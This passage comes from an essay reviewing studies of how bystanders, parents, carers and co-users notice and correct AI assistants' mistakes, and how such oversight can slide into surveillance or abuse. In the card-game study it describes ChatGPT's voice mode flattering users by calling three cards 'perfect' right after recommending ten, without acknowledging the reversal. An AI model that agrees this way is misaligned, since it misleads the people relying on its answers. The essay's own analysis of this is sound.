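Nadella also wants the controls on a model to sit outside it, because companies can't fully explain or predict a model's behaviour. A home assistant could do this with simple, separate software that listens for a few stop words and cuts off the speech or action. The language model could work out what the bystander meant after the assistant had stopped. Such software would miss "He's already had them!", which doesn't contain a stop word, so the model would still have to recognise less direct warnings.

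His principles include tamper-proof records of what models do. In an office, a record of who stopped an agent and why could expose a colleague who kept sabotaging it, but in a home, a controlling partner could use the same record to find out exactly when somebody had asked for help. A household assistant could avoid keeping a permanent log by telling the user at the time that someone had asked it to stop, then deleting the audio.

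## Do people nearby notice mistakes and speak up?

The four views differ on what a system should do with an interjection, but they matter only if someone interjects. The daughter in the kitchen heard the assistant, understood what it was telling her father, knew it was wrong, and called out loudly enough for the microphone to pick up. If bystanders often miss one of these steps, the rules for handling what they say will rarely apply.

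Most of the evidence comes from recordings of people using voice assistants and robots around other people. In one, a man corrects an assistant's answer and takes care that the assistant doesn't pick up what he says.

### The card game

Rudaz, Broth and Mlynář (2025), in *Everything Counts*, analysed two sets of recordings made in France. The first covers 100 encounters in a museum in 2022 between visitors and Pepper, a humanoid robot with scripted conversation. The second covers 11 sessions from 2025 in which people talked to ChatGPT's voice mode on a phone while doing something else, such as reading the newspaper. Rudaz filmed these sessions for a study of how older adults use voice assistants.

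The three researchers used conversation analysis, a method that examines how people respond, moment by moment, to what others say and do. They transcribed words, pauses, whispers, glances and gestures on a single timeline. They then went through each extract together in two sessions, and in at least one more with experienced analysts from outside the project. The method shows in detail how people deal with a problem, but it doesn't measure how often it comes up.

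In the card game, Cédric, a beginner, holds the phone and asks ChatGPT how to play. Guillaume and Adrien, who know the game better, sit at the table with him. When ChatGPT explains that every player receives a certain number of cards, Guillaume starts dealing and Cédric asks how many. Guillaume holds up three fingers and mouths "trois".

Cédric interrupts the assistant and asks it the same question. It replies that each player generally starts with ten cards, though the players can change the number. Adrien quietly asks Guillaume, "Ten cards?" Guillaume holds up three fingers again, mouths "three" and shakes his head, while the assistant adds that ten is a good number to begin with. Cédric then tells the phone that his friend would prefer to play with three. The assistant answers that three cards each is perfect to start with and moves on to the next instruction, without mentioning that it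 had just recommended ten. Adrien smiles and laughs almost inaudibly.

Bystander oversight partly worked. Two bystanders followed the exchange and disagreed with the answer, and the number they wanted reached the assistant, but only because Cédric passed it on. Guillaume had shaken his head because he thought the answer was wrong, but Cédric reported this as a preference. An assistant told "he prefers three" gets no sign that it may be explaining the wrong game.

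Ten wasn't clearly a mistake, since card games have many variants and the assistant had told the players they could choose. Guillaume's advantage was that he knew how this group played, much as the daughter knew what her father had swallowed. The assistant's quick agreement is more worrying, because if it calls any number perfect as soon as somebody asks for it, it can't help the players when the bystander is wrong.

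### Keeping a correction out of earshot

Rudaz and colleagues argue that Guillaume mouthed the word because the phone might have responded to anything it heard. They call this the "omnirelevance" of speech. The system treated every audible remark as a turn that needed an answer, so people nearby had to manage their voices even when they were talking to each other.

The friends avoided only sound, the one thing that would have triggered a reply from the assistant. Its voice mode could also take in pictures, but they made no effort to hide their gestures from the phone's camera, so they weren't keeping secrets from the assistant.

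Another session shows a user learning to do this. Emma, who has lost her central vision, was using a voice assistant for the first time and wanted it to read her a newspaper article. Whenever it said it would go on, she answered "yes" or "okay", as most people would to a helpful neighbour. Five times, the assistant began its next sentence and broke off after a few words because it treated her "okay" as an interruption. When she whispered a "yes", it carried on. After the fifth breakdown, she twisted her mouth and clicked her tongue, and she made no more of these acknowledgements in the remaining minutes of the session.

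A bystander's murmur would have stopped the reading just as easily, so bystanders have the same reason to keep quiet. Barge-in may even discourage people from talking near the device at all. Rudaz and colleagues didn't measure how many corrections people hold back for this reason.

People took less trouble to avoid being heard by the museum robot, Pepper. As Tom was saying goodbye to it, Ana, who was watching, said softly, "You are not very smart." She worded this as if she were speaking to Pepper, but meant only Tom to hear. Pepper heard so poorly that lowering her voice was enough. The card players, who had a far better microphone on the table, resorted to mouthing words and using finger signs. Better hearing may therefore lead people to hide their corrections more carefully, unless the system also gets better at judging which remarks to answer. Rudaz and colleagues raise this possibility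 but decline to generalise from so few extracts.

Their caution is justified, because the article is based on three extracts and we don't know how often people in the other sessions corrected an assistant aloud. Adrien is also Rudaz, who was playing and filming and had told the others about his research. His whispered "Ten cards?" is therefore weak evidence of how people behave when no researcher is present. Guillaume's first silent "three" is better evidence, because it came before Adrien had said anything in the extract.

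Guillaume may also have mouthed the answer simply to avoid talking over the assistant while Cédric was listening to it, as people do when a friend is on the phone. If so, he might have stayed silent even if the assistant had ignored everyone but Cédric.

### Smart speakers at home

In earlier recordings from homes, many people speak up, but seldom to correct a fact. For *Voice Interfaces in Everyday Life* (2018), Porcheron, Fischer and colleagues put an Amazon Echo in five homes for a month. A separate recorder saved the minute before each use of the wake word and at least a minute after it. The resulting six hours or so of audio contain 883 requests, including those of Susan, Carl and their children, Emma and Liam. There was no video, so the recordings would have missed a gesture like Guillaume's.

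When the Echo failed, the whole family tried to get it working. At one meal, Susan asked it to "set us a family quiz", and it replied that it couldn't find the answer to her question. Emma tried almost the same words and Liam added "please", but neither request worked. Carl then changed the verb to "enable", and the Echo offered them a quiz. He had heard the others fail and tried something different, though nobody had put him in charge of the device.

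The family also objected to each other's requests. Emma said "Alexa" and was about to ask for music her parents didn't want when Susan cut in with "no, hold on a minute". Emma finished her request more loudly and the music started. The Echo didn't act on Susan's objection, which was audible but aimed at her daughter.

Porcheron and colleagues noticed that people often fell silent while someone addressed the Echo, and stayed silent while they waited for its answer. The silence probably helped the device pick up the request, but it also left little room for objections. Carl once used the 1.3-second pause after Emma said "Alexa" to question whether a game was really called "Beat the Intro".

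At a New Year's party recorded in the same study, someone did complain to the device itself. Reeves and Porcheron's *This is not what we wanted* describes how Isabel asked for New Year's music, but the Echo misrecognised her request and played instrumental jazz. She laughed and told it that this wasn't what they wanted, but the jazz continued. Nikos told it to shut up, and Isabel jokingly apologised to the Echo for his rudeness. The music stopped only when he said "stop".

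Reeves and Porcheron take the mock apology as a sign that people remain answerable to each other for what they say to a machine. This could help bystander oversight, since others may object when someone misuses a device in front of them. It could also discourage oversight if a guest feels it is rude to contradict the host's assistant.

Habscheid, Hector and Hrncal (2023), in *Human and Non-Human Agency as Practical Accomplishment*, found similar behaviour in eight German households. They had 106 minutes of video from the day each household set up its smart speaker, and about 18 hours of audio from later use. Two flatmates, Alex and Lukas, tested theirs with a puzzle about Covid incidence rates and the days until Christmas, and it answered with a passage about the twelve days of Christmas. Alex said "hmhm, sure" and looked at Lukas. Lukas then asked for the number of cases in their city, got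 information about postcodes, and told Alex that Alexa couldn't cope.

Both men recognised that the answers were useless, but they said so to each other rather than to the speaker. Habscheid and colleagues call this kind of talk about the device a "meta-interaction space". A company that looked only at the requests addressed to its speaker would see Lukas rephrase a question but would not learn that the men found the answers useless.

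Some people even discouraged others from interrupting the device. In another household, Jan-Ole asked the speaker to tell his girlfriend's father a joke while she and her mother were laughing in the kitchen. He complained that Alexa was telling a joke, indirectly asking them to be quiet. He probably wouldn't have welcomed a correction from the kitchen then either.

These recordings show that people near a smart speaker often follow what is going on and say what they think. But the failures were easy to recognise, because nobody needs special knowledge to notice that the quiz hasn't started or that the wrong music is playing. The father's assistant, by contrast, would have sounded normal as it told him to take a second dose.

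### How the devices have changed

The Echo recordings date from 2018 or earlier and the German ones from the Covid pandemic, before language models were common in household speakers. Speakers then needed a wake word and a recognisable command, and often gave no hint of what they had misheard. Habscheid and colleagues note that the speakers they studied couldn't hold a proper conversation with more than one person.

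Many of these limits have eased. Voice assistants can now keep a session open without a wake word and interpret vague complaints, so Isabel's remark about the music would probably get her a different playlist. Emma's difficulties in 2025 came from a design that treated every sound as a turn. Developers can now use word-based turn detection or a full-duplex system instead.

These improvements make a mistake easier to correct once somebody has noticed it, but they may also make mistakes harder to notice. The old Echo usually failed by doing nothing, doing the wrong thing or saying it had no answer, while a modern assistant can state a wrong number fluently and give a reason for it. The home recordings are therefore still useful for studying how people treat each other around a device, but they are a poor guide to how often people would notice today's errors.

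### Bystanders who defend the machine

Bystanders sometimes notice that a machine is behaving oddly but make excuses for it. Rudaz and Licoppe (2025), in *Playing the Robot's Advocate*, studied 200 encounters with the Pepper robot at a Paris science museum in July 2022. In one, a visitor asked for a joke and the robot kept dancing. Two people behind him suggested that it hadn't finished its dance and that he was disturbing it. The robot then told him to say "stop dancing" to make it stop. He did, and it replied that it couldn't stop because it wasn't dancing. One of the bystanders decided that the robot was teasing the visitor.

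In the other encounter, Pepper had just explained its name when a girl called Emilie laughed and jumped towards it. The robot said "Excuse me?", as it was programmed to do when it heard sounds but couldn't make out any words. Emilie protested that she hadn't said anything. The two people with her told her that the robot had introduced itself and she should do the same, so she gave it her name.

The robot had misheard a laugh, and the bystanders corrected the child. They may not have been fooled, as Rudaz and Licoppe suggest they were using the robot to teach her manners. The people who joked about the dancing were enjoying themselves. But in both cases, the person talking to the robot heard a plausible explanation of its behaviour from someone they had reason to trust. A relative who assumes that the assistant must know about a change of prescription could give the father in the kitchen a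 similar explanation, with much worse results.

Rudaz and Licoppe searched their recordings for this behaviour, so two examples don't show how common it is. The novelty of a humanoid robot probably also encouraged people to play along. Still, a bystander can make a user more confident in a wrong answer, and any fair estimate of the benefits of bystander oversight has to subtract such cases.

### Coworkers, passengers and friends

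Even coworkers, who often know the subject and share responsibility for the result, may miss an AI system's errors. *Are We On Track?* (2025) studied AI support in work meetings, including a tool that displayed the goals an AI system had inferred for the meeting. Six participants at first accepted these goals as accurate, and found discrepancies only when interviewers questioned them further.

A second tool interrupted the meeting with questions, and some participants quickly noticed when a question was irrelevant or badly timed. They were frustrated at having to steer the conversation back. People may examine a machine's output more closely when it gets in their way, which would make them more likely to notice spoken errors than errors on a screen. But these participants may have been reacting more to the interruption than to the error.

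*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) followed a person working with a team of AI agents through three experiments and recorded who introduced and who caught each error. The person caught 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors made by one group of agents, and agents caught the rest. This person was a working member of the team, so the figures don't describe a bystander. They do show that someone with expertise and a reason to pay attention can leave others to catch most of the errors. The tally includes only errors that someone caught, so the number that everyone missed is unknown.

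The friends in the card game and at the New Year's party were relaxed about contradicting the assistant and laughing at it. But a wrong number of cards harmed nobody, and friends might be more hesitant if the assistant were advising one of them about a debt or an illness.

Passengers would be well placed to oversee an assistant in a car, since the driver has to watch the road and can't easily check a screen. But none of these studies recorded passengers responding to an assistant's mistakes. Chen and colleagues reviewed assistants that come to involve other people, and only one of the 118 risk instances they found concerned a vehicle.

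The review also points to a way users can avoid oversight altogether. On shared accounts, people who expected others to read their conversations left out sensitive details, deleted their histories or moved to a private account. Someone with an embarrassing question will probably wait until the room is empty, so nobody else will hear the answer.

### Counting the errors people catch

None of these studies measures how often bystanders catch an AI system's mistakes. The closest count comes from *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026), in which Stiber, Khan and colleagues left a coffee robot in a university hallway for about three weeks, with no experimenter present while people used it. They programmed it to make occasional errors, such as leaving out the coffee capsule, and it also made unplanned ones. It made 43 errors across 39 visits by 49 people.

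People reacted to all but one of the 43, by smiling, leaning in, talking or reaching over to help. They talked to others in their group after 51% of the errors and to the robot after only 14%. (The published total for all talk, 49%, must be a slip, since talk within groups alone exceeds it.)

When a group was present, somebody gave details about the error, such as its cause, in 22 of 23 cases. People on their own did so in 3 of 20. A robot that could understand such talk would learn much more from two friends discussing its mistake than from one person frowning at it, even though the friends weren't speaking to it.

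Other results are less encouraging:

- On average, 19 seconds passed between the first visible sign of an error and the first reaction, though the delay varied widely. That is soon enough to save a cup of coffee, but the father could swallow his tablets in less time.
- Some people took three of the robot's normal actions for errors, including its habit of stacking two cups to protect their fingers from the heat. Others caused new errors by trying to help.
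- In 6 of the 13 visits with more than one error, people lost interest and looked at their phones, read the consent form or walked away.

The detection rate almost certainly overstates how often bystanders notice mistakes. A dropped capsule is easy to see, and the people in the study had a reason to watch the robot because they were waiting for their own coffee. Stiber and colleagues analysed only people who had stepped up to use the robot, and left out what passers-by said.

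Oh and colleagues tested Jarvis, the meeting agent that corrects people's factual mistakes, with errors that nobody could see. In the live sessions, a researcher led the discussion of a scientific paper and deliberately misstated facts from it. Of the 84 planted errors, the other participants corrected 10 first, Jarvis acted on 52, and 22 went uncorrected. Participants were also first to correct 4 of the 32 accidental mistakes.

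The 12% catch rate shouldn't be generalized beyond this experiment. Jarvis often stepped in within two turns, so participants had little time to respond, and many of the planted errors concerned details deep in the paper. The errors also came from a person leading a meeting, whom people might be more reluctant to contradict than a machine. On the other hand, participants had read the paper beforehand and knew that errors were coming, which should have made them more alert than a family at dinner. The experiment's method is more valuable than its catch rate, because the researchers knew exactly which statements were false.

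### Planting errors in shared rooms

The same method could measure bystander oversight directly. Researchers would give households, groups of friends and office teams an assistant to use for their own purposes, and make it give a wrong answer from time to time. They would then count how many errors somebody noticed, how many of those somebody voiced, and how many of the voiced corrections led the assistant to change what it said or did. Multiplying the three shares gives the proportion of errors that bystanders actually put right:

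corrected = noticed × voiced × acted on

Suppose bystanders noticed 60% of the errors and spoke up about half of those, and the assistant acted on two-thirds of their corrections. About 20% of the errors would be corrected (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.67). These numbers are invented, but they show why each step needs to be counted separately. If the assistant acted on every spoken correction, the total would rise only to 30%, because nobody spoke up about the other 70%.

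Noticing is the hardest step to count because a person can notice an error and keep quiet. After the session, the researchers could show each participant a list of the assistant's right and wrong answers and ask privately which ones had seemed wrong at the time. Hindsight would inflate the count, but the number of correct answers that participants marked as wrong would show how much they were guessing. The researchers would also need video, because a sound recording would have missed Guillaume's "three". They would have to note whether each correction went to the assistant or to the primary user, who might change it when passing it on.

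Participants would have to agree beforehand that the assistant might mislead them, without knowing when or about what. The errors should be harmless, such as the wrong year for a film, and the researchers should correct them afterwards. In some sessions the primary user should be alone, so that the researchers can measure how many errors people catch without help. The researchers should also look at what happens when the assistant is correct, because a bystander who talks a user out of a correct answer does harm.

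Such a study would have to be fairly large. Even if corrections were independent of each other, with 400 planted errors and a true correction rate of 30%, the result would be accurate to within about 4.5 percentage points either way. Corrections within a household wouldn't be independent, because one outspoken person could make most of them, so the researchers would need many households as well as many errors.

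They could also show why Guillaume kept his voice down. Half the groups would get an assistant that replies to any voice, and half would get one that replies only when addressed. Everyone would be told how theirs works. If people with the second assistant corrected it aloud, fear of setting off a reply probably kept the others quiet. If they still mouthed corrections and held up fingers, they were more likely trying not to talk over it.

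## Does oversight by parents, carers and co-users help the person overseen?

Relatives who notice an AI system's mistakes can protect the person using it, because they know the person and care what happens to them. But relatives can also be wrong. Constant checking is tiring for everyone, and it can turn into surveillance. For example, a daughter who stops her father from taking a double dose of medicine might later read through his private questions to the assistant.

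### Parents who share ChatGPT with their children

Parents have the clearest reason to oversee someone else's use of AI, since they are responsible for their children. In *Exploring Families' Use and Mediation of Generative AI*, Zhang, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) analysed interviews with 12 US families who shared a ChatGPT account and had at least one child aged 8 to 18. They describe six family profiles: skeptical, cautious, hands-on, together, trusting and independent. The profiles differ in how much parents control the child's use, how far the family trusts ChatGPT's safeguards and answers, and how often parents and children use it together.

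In nine of the families, parents and children used ChatGPT together at least occasionally, and in four of those the child used it only with a parent. Six families required the child to ask permission. One parent screened prompts before the children submitted them, and another read the child's conversations afterwards. One family had no rules for ChatGPT.

Most of these measures control the child rather than check the system, which is the purpose of bystander oversight. The parents' most common worry, raised by seven families, was that children would misuse ChatGPT, for example to cheat at school. Five worried about wrong answers. Eight families trusted generative AI more than other technologies and media. One parent had few privacy concerns because the child was "not actually talking to a person".

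Some family members used ChatGPT to check each other. When a parent and child disagreed about the right way to solve a maths problem, they asked it to explain the steps. Another family used it to settle an argument about what to call a shell. A parent who relies on ChatGPT to settle disagreements is less likely to notice when it is wrong.

One parent took a more promising approach and paused the interview to teach the children how to compare information from different sources. Children can use that skill when no adult is in the room, and they will need it because supervision at home doesn't cover what they do elsewhere. In another interview, a boy admitted that he had secretly opened an account at school to look up maths problems, and his parent praised his honesty.

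Zhang and colleagues interviewed parents and children together, so some children may have held back things they didn't want their parents to know. The families had volunteered through social media advertisements and email lists, and were better educated than average. The interviews also predate ChatGPT's parental controls, and some families still talked about Bard, a name Google dropped in February 2024. The interviews show how families divide up oversight, but don't measure whether it made the children safer.

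### The effort of staying in control

Parents may find it hard to supervise an AI system closely while talking to a child, even if they want to. Mei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting AI to the Moment*, studied a system that listens to a parent and child talking and helps the parent. First, eight parents of children aged six to eight each recorded a ten-minute conversation about a daily difficulty, such as a quarrel with a friend, and then marked the moments when AI could have helped.

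Most of these parents wanted the AI to suggest which kinds of help to turn on, but they wanted to make the final decision themselves. They also thought frequent switching would disrupt the conversation, and they proposed one-click buttons and voice commands to make switching easier.

Mei and colleagues then built COMPASS, which offers six kinds of help. It can provide a scenario to discuss, suggest what the parent might say, comment on how the parent is doing, summarise the conversation, speak to the child directly, or generate images. Each can be on or off, so there are 64 combinations.

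In a laboratory study, 21 parents used COMPASS during a 20-minute conversation with their child. They changed the combination 7.9 times on average, and together they tried 41 of the 64 combinations. Parents under a heavier mental load relied more on suggested wording and summaries. Parents were also more likely to let the AI speak to the child when emotions were intense. This is worrying for oversight, because an upset parent is probably less able to check what the AI says.

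The AI could also strengthen a parent's authority. One parent liked that it repeated the parent's view because this made the view more convincing to the child, though the repetition would be just as persuasive if the parent were wrong.

These parents were steering an AI that helped them talk, not supervising a child's use of one. All of them were Chinese, 17 of the 21 were mothers, and the researchers didn't measure how the children fared. But the study shows that having the final say takes attention, and a father who overhears a homework answer while cooking has much less attention to spare than a parent sitting at a laptop in a laboratory.

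### Young children and AI toys

Young children need more help from adults because they are less able to recognise a machine's mistakes. Researchers at the University of Cambridge observed children playing with Gabbo, a cuddly toy with a built-in chatbot. A photograph published by Christ's College, Cambridge shows a parent joining in one of the sessions. Dezeen (2026) reports that the toy repeatedly blocked social and pretend play, which are both important to children's development. When a three-year-old said "I'm sad", the toy replied "Don't worry!" and said it was happy, according to UNB's *Researchers warn AI toys for toddlers may misread emotions, call for regulation*.

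A parent sitting next to the child could put this right in seconds by asking what was wrong. Correcting the toy would be harder, because it failed to recognise interruptions and couldn't tell adults' voices from children's. If a mother said "She's upset, stop joking", the toy might mistake this for another remark from her daughter. Her presence would still help, but mainly because she could talk to her daughter herself.

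The Cambridge study was designed to examine how the toy affects children, so it doesn't test how much a parent's presence helps. *Understanding Parents' Complex Views of AI for Children's Pretend Play* (2026) comes closer. It reports interviews with ten US parents about AI-supported pretend play as a game that parents and children could share. However, the parents were responding to a description and storyboards, and they may feel differently after playing such a game many times.

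Children can also object for themselves. UW News' *Curiosity, frustration and antipathy* (2026) reports that eight children who tried AI toys at the University of Washington were curious at first but also became frustrated and hostile. A nearby parent can take such a reaction seriously even if the toy doesn't respond to it.

### Sitting alongside, reading transcripts and receiving alerts

Parents can oversee a child's use of AI by sitting with the child, reading the conversations later, or having the system alert them to a problem. Only the first is bystander oversight in the strict sense, because a parent can read a transcript or receive an alert from anywhere.

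| | Sitting alongside | Reading transcripts | Receiving alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the parent finds out | During the exchange | Hours or days later | After the system flags a problem |
| What the parent learns | The words and the child's reaction | The words | Whatever the alert contains |
| Main cost to the parent | Being there | Reading it all | False alarms and missed problems |
| Main cost to the child | No private conversations | No private record | Exposure if the system flags something |

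Of the three, only sitting alongside lets a parent correct a wrong answer before the child acts on it. It also lets the parent explain why the answer is wrong. In Digital Wellness Lab's *Key Takeaways from Our 2024 Pulse Survey on Voice Assistants & GenAI*, 76% of parents of children aged 3 to 12 said they had talked with their child about how the child used voice assistants, and 64% had discussed whether the information was accurate. But the survey asked whether they had ever done so, so a single conversation would count. 70% also thought that voice assistants improved their child's access to accurate information, so many of them may not have been looking for mistakes.

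Transcripts make patterns easier to spot. A parent who overhears one question about dieting may think nothing of it, but would worry if a transcript showed 40 such questions in a month. The parent in Zhang and colleagues' study who read her child's conversations used them partly to start friendly chats about school and books. In another family, a parent and daughter looked through each other's histories for fun, which is quite different from a parent secretly reading everything a child writes.

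A transcript also creates a record that other people may see, whereas a parent sitting in the room can oversee a child without one. In January 2026 two security researchers found that anyone with a Google account could log in to a web portal run by the toy company Bondu and see roughly 50,000 conversations between children and the company's toys. Bondu had built the portal partly so that parents could check on their own children. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle US government allegations that it had kept children's Alexa recordings for years and undermined parents' requests to delete them.

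Alerts are meant to protect children without showing parents everything. The case for them is strongest when a child is in danger and tells only an AI about it. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They had discovered his conversations with ChatGPT about suicide only after his death. The next month, OpenAI introduced controls that let parents link their account to their teenager's, set quiet hours and turn off features such as voice. Parents couldn't read the conversations, but OpenAI said it might notify them if its software and human reviewers found signs of a serious risk, such as self-harm.

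Human reviewers are necessary because real emergencies are rare, so even accurate software produces mostly false alarms. In an invented example, a service has a million teenage users, and 1,000 of them are in serious danger in a given week. If its software flags 90% of those in danger and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it produces 900 correct flags and 9,990 false ones, so about one flag in twelve is correct. Sending every flag to parents would frighten thousands of families for no reason. Having staff check the flags first reduces false alarms, but strangers then read what the teenagers wrote, and the check takes time that a child in danger may not have.

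Alerts also work badly for ordinary mistakes, such as wrong homework answers, because software that could reliably detect them could avoid giving them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that systems could notify parents when a child shares personal information. Software can detect this more easily because it doesn't need a correct answer to compare against.

Research on older parental controls gives only indirect evidence about chatbots. *Families' Vision of Generative AI Agents for Household Safety* (Wen, Liu and Yao, 2025) cites studies in which effective use of parental-control apps reduced children's exposure to inappropriate content. It also cites studies in which excessive monitoring strained parent-child relationships, and others in which children evaded the monitoring. Those apps mostly filtered content, limited screen time or tracked location. A record of everything a child has asked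 an AI system reveals far more, so it could plausibly do more good and more harm.

### Older adults and the people who help them

Adults who struggle with voice assistants could also benefit from help, but the best recordings of older people using them at home contain little of it. For *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants*, Mahmood, Wang and Huang put Amazon Echo speakers in 15 homes for four weeks. A separate device recorded each exchange and the ten seconds after it, which captured what people said when something went wrong. Eleven participants lived alone, and the other homes belonged to couples.

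About a quarter of the 2,552 exchanges contained an error, and the rate stayed between 20% and 30% throughout the month. Participants fixed only about 25% of errors on their next attempt, and they eventually solved 46% of problems if each chain of failed attempts counts as one problem. More than half of their questions about health resulted in errors. Another person might have helped with many of these problems, but getting help from family or friends came up only twice in the interviews.

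One woman who lived alone had trouble stopping a medication reminder. She told Alexa that she had taken her medicine, and it said it didn't know that. She tried again and got a similar answer. When she said "Cancel medicine", it asked for the date or time of the event to delete. The reminder stopped when she said "Cancel the alert". A relative in the room could have told her which words to use. Current assistants would probably understand her the first time, which is a better solution for someone who lives alone.

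Other problems would remain even with a better language model. Some participants asked "What am I supposed to do?" when a reminder rang without a message. A carer who had set the reminder could answer, but the assistant could not if nobody had told it what the reminder was for. Mahmood and colleagues suggest that the assistant should ask for more detail when somebody sets a reminder, which would help even when the carer is out.

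The couples' recordings include a correction that made things worse. A man asked Alexa for a "10-minute warning", and it started a ten-minute timer. His wife assumed that his wording wouldn't work and talked over Alexa's confirmation to tell him that he needed to say "timer for 10 minutes". He was confused but did as she said, and Alexa started a second timer.

On another occasion, the same man asked Alexa to play "the history of Tony Bennett". His wife doubted that the request made sense, and this time she was right. Mahmood and colleagues conclude that he overestimated what Alexa could do and she underestimated it. He had no easy way to tell the good advice he got from the bad.

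Four couples are too few to show whether living with someone reduces errors overall. The researchers also used an older version of Alexa, and few participants tried the ChatGPT-3.5 feature added for the last two weeks. The study is much better evidence that many older people have to deal with these problems alone, and an assistant that depends on bystander oversight would leave them unprotected.

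### Living alone with dementia

The need for help is greater when the user has dementia. *Doing Virtual Companionship with Alexa* (Hall, Albert and Peel, 2024) studies a woman it calls Annabelle, who had been living with dementia for about 12 years. She lived alone in a flat in a complex with specialised dementia care, but had no daily care visits. The researchers recorded her living room for several weeks and selected about 30 minutes of video to analyse.

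Annabelle, who has dementia, competently used Alexa to turn the lights on and off and to set a reminder for a talk that afternoon, answering when Alexa asked what the reminder was for. Her example is a reason for relatives not to assume that someone with dementia needs supervision for everything.

At other times she had nobody to help her. When an alarm went off, she said she didn't understand why and didn't appreciate it. She asked Alexa where her glasses were and immediately added that Alexa didn't know. In one scene she asked herself what she was doing, answered that she didn't know, and talked about what an absent "he" would tell her to do. A visiting relative could have explained the alarm or helped look for the glasses. The study can't show whether carers usually do this well, because no carer was present.

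Annabelle's use of Alexa shows how much a monitoring system could reveal. She often talked to herself without saying the wake word, so Alexa didn't respond. She expressed confusion, said "I give up", and called Alexa stupid, then wondered whether she should be so rude. If an always-listening assistant sent these remarks to her family, they might realise sooner that she needed help. They might also start treating every muttered complaint as a symptom. Hall and colleagues note that many technologies for care at home focus more on sharing people's data with relatives and care providers than on helping those people live as they choose.

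Annabelle had the capacity to consent to the study. She could turn the camera off whenever she liked and delete recordings before the researchers used them. Families who monitor a relative at home could offer the same choices, though many probably wouldn't think of it.

### What people stop asking

Oversight can also make people less willing to use a system for things that matter to them. In *Don't Look, But I Know You Do*, Song, Lee and colleagues (2026) surveyed 245 people in Korea who shared accounts for AI services such as ChatGPT, and interviewed 36 people. Families were the most common group to share an account. People sharing an account could usually see the titles of each other's conversations and open them.

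Most people disapproved of reading others' chats in a shared account, and 57 of the 91 coded survey statements about account rules concerned privacy. But 30 of the 36 interviewees admitted that they had done it, and one described it as almost voyeuristic. Opening a conversation often left no trace, so the person who had written it couldn't tell that someone else had opened it.

People therefore protected themselves. One rule was to delete sensitive questions after asking them. Some users never entered anything personal, and one, who felt self-conscious sharing an account with close friends, preferred to share with strangers.

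This is a serious problem for the argument that oversight protects people. People are likely to hide questions about a lump, a debt or a violent partner, where a wrong answer could do real damage. Leaving out details can also make the answer worse. If the father doesn't mention how much he drinks because his daughter may see the conversation, the assistant can't warn him about mixing alcohol with his tablets.

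The people in the study shared accounts mainly to save money or do someone a favour, and few were trying to catch an AI system's mistakes. They were mostly young or middle-aged adults recruited through contacts and online communities, so 30 out of 36 doesn't show how common snooping is in general. But their reasons for hiding things would apply at least as strongly if somebody had said they intended to check.

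Being overheard can have a similar effect. Song and colleagues cite earlier research in which people joked or showed off to a public chatbot when friends were nearby, stayed formal around strangers, and were more direct when alone. Users who can see a listener in the room can wait or lower their voices, but they can't adjust to a relative who reads the transcripts without their knowledge.

Designers could make remote checking more visible too. Song and colleagues describe a study of couples in which people monitored a partner less when the partner could tell. They were more accountable when their monitoring was visible, and hiding it encouraged voyeurism. An assistant that told the father "Your daughter read yesterday's conversation" would probably discourage her from looking out of curiosity. She could still look when she was worried and explain why afterwards.

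Spouses may have different understandings of what they have agreed about privacy. In one married couple, one partner said that they could look at each other's conversations, and the other insisted that they should respect each other's privacy. A system that assumed family members were happy to share would have been wrong about the second partner.

### Controlling partners

A controlling partner can use the same access to dominate somebody, and he needs no hacking skills if he knows the password or set up the system. In *A Stalker's Paradise* (2018), Freed, Palmer and colleagues drew on focus groups and interviews with 39 survivors of abuse and 50 professionals, and found that many abusers used the ordinary controls of devices and accounts they could already log in to. Most security measures are meant to keep strangers out, so they do little against someone with a valid account.

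Smart-home devices extend this control to the home. In 2018 a British court jailed a man for 11 months for stalking his estranged wife. He had listened to her through the microphone of a wall-mounted tablet that controlled the heating and lights. Other abusers have remotely changed the temperature, turned lights on and off, or watched through cameras. This can make a victim feel that she is never alone at home.

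An abuser who can see a woman's location history might learn that she visited a solicitor. Her conversations with an AI assistant could also reveal what she wanted to ask, how frightened she was and when she planned to leave. Song and colleagues cite research on survivors who opened secret email or social media accounts to keep in touch with people who supported them. One woman turned off her phone's location tracking completely because her former husband had logged in to her Google account. This made her safer from him, but she lost the use of maps and location sharing with friends.

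Alerts are especially hard to design here, because an assistant that detects signs of abuse and notifies "the family" might notify the abuser. Letting a user see who has read her conversations could warn her that somebody is watching, but the abuser might see that she has checked. A safer system would give each adult a private space that the account owner couldn't open or detect. Many households have no such space because they share one login or one kitchen speaker.

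An assistant usually can't tell a worried husband from a controlling one, since both may say they only want to keep their wives safe. Companies should therefore design remote access to guard against abuse, even if most relatives who check on each other aren't abusive and the design makes oversight less convenient for them.

### A teenager's claim to privacy and an adult's

There are good reasons to let parents intervene in a teenager's use of AI. She is still learning to make decisions, and her parents have a duty to protect her while she does. She may not recognise a manipulative conversation, and may not tell anyone if she is in danger. Her parents may also know things that a company doesn't, such as that her grandmother has just died or that she has had an eating disorder.

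A teenager also needs some privacy to grow up. A 15-year-old may want to ask about sex, religion or whether her parents are treating her fairly, and parents who read every question could stop her from asking. For some teenagers, such as a gay child in a hostile family, having parents read the conversation could be more dangerous than the conversation itself. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child protects children from arbitrary interference with their privacy. It also says that parents' guidance should take account of a child's "evolving capacities", which implies that supervision should lighten as the child gets older.

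Teenagers in Wen and colleagues' study wanted a say in how information about their safety reached their parents. The researchers interviewed 13 parent-child pairs, with children aged 13 to 15, then asked each pair to design AI agents for the home. Families imagined several agents with separate jobs, including a household manager, a tutor and a therapist, and wanted clear limits on what information these agents could share with each other.

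Wen and colleagues propose that each agent should keep its own memory and ask for consent during the conversation before it shares anything. The tutor could then tell a parent that a boy was struggling with algebra without knowing what he had told the therapist. Asking for consent would also let him decide how to raise a problem, or ask the agent to help him explain it. If he were in immediate danger and refused, the system should still be able to tell a suitable adult what they need to know to keep him safe, and he should have been told about this exception when he started using it. The families were imagining future systems, so we don't know whether he would still confide in one that could share information after he refused.

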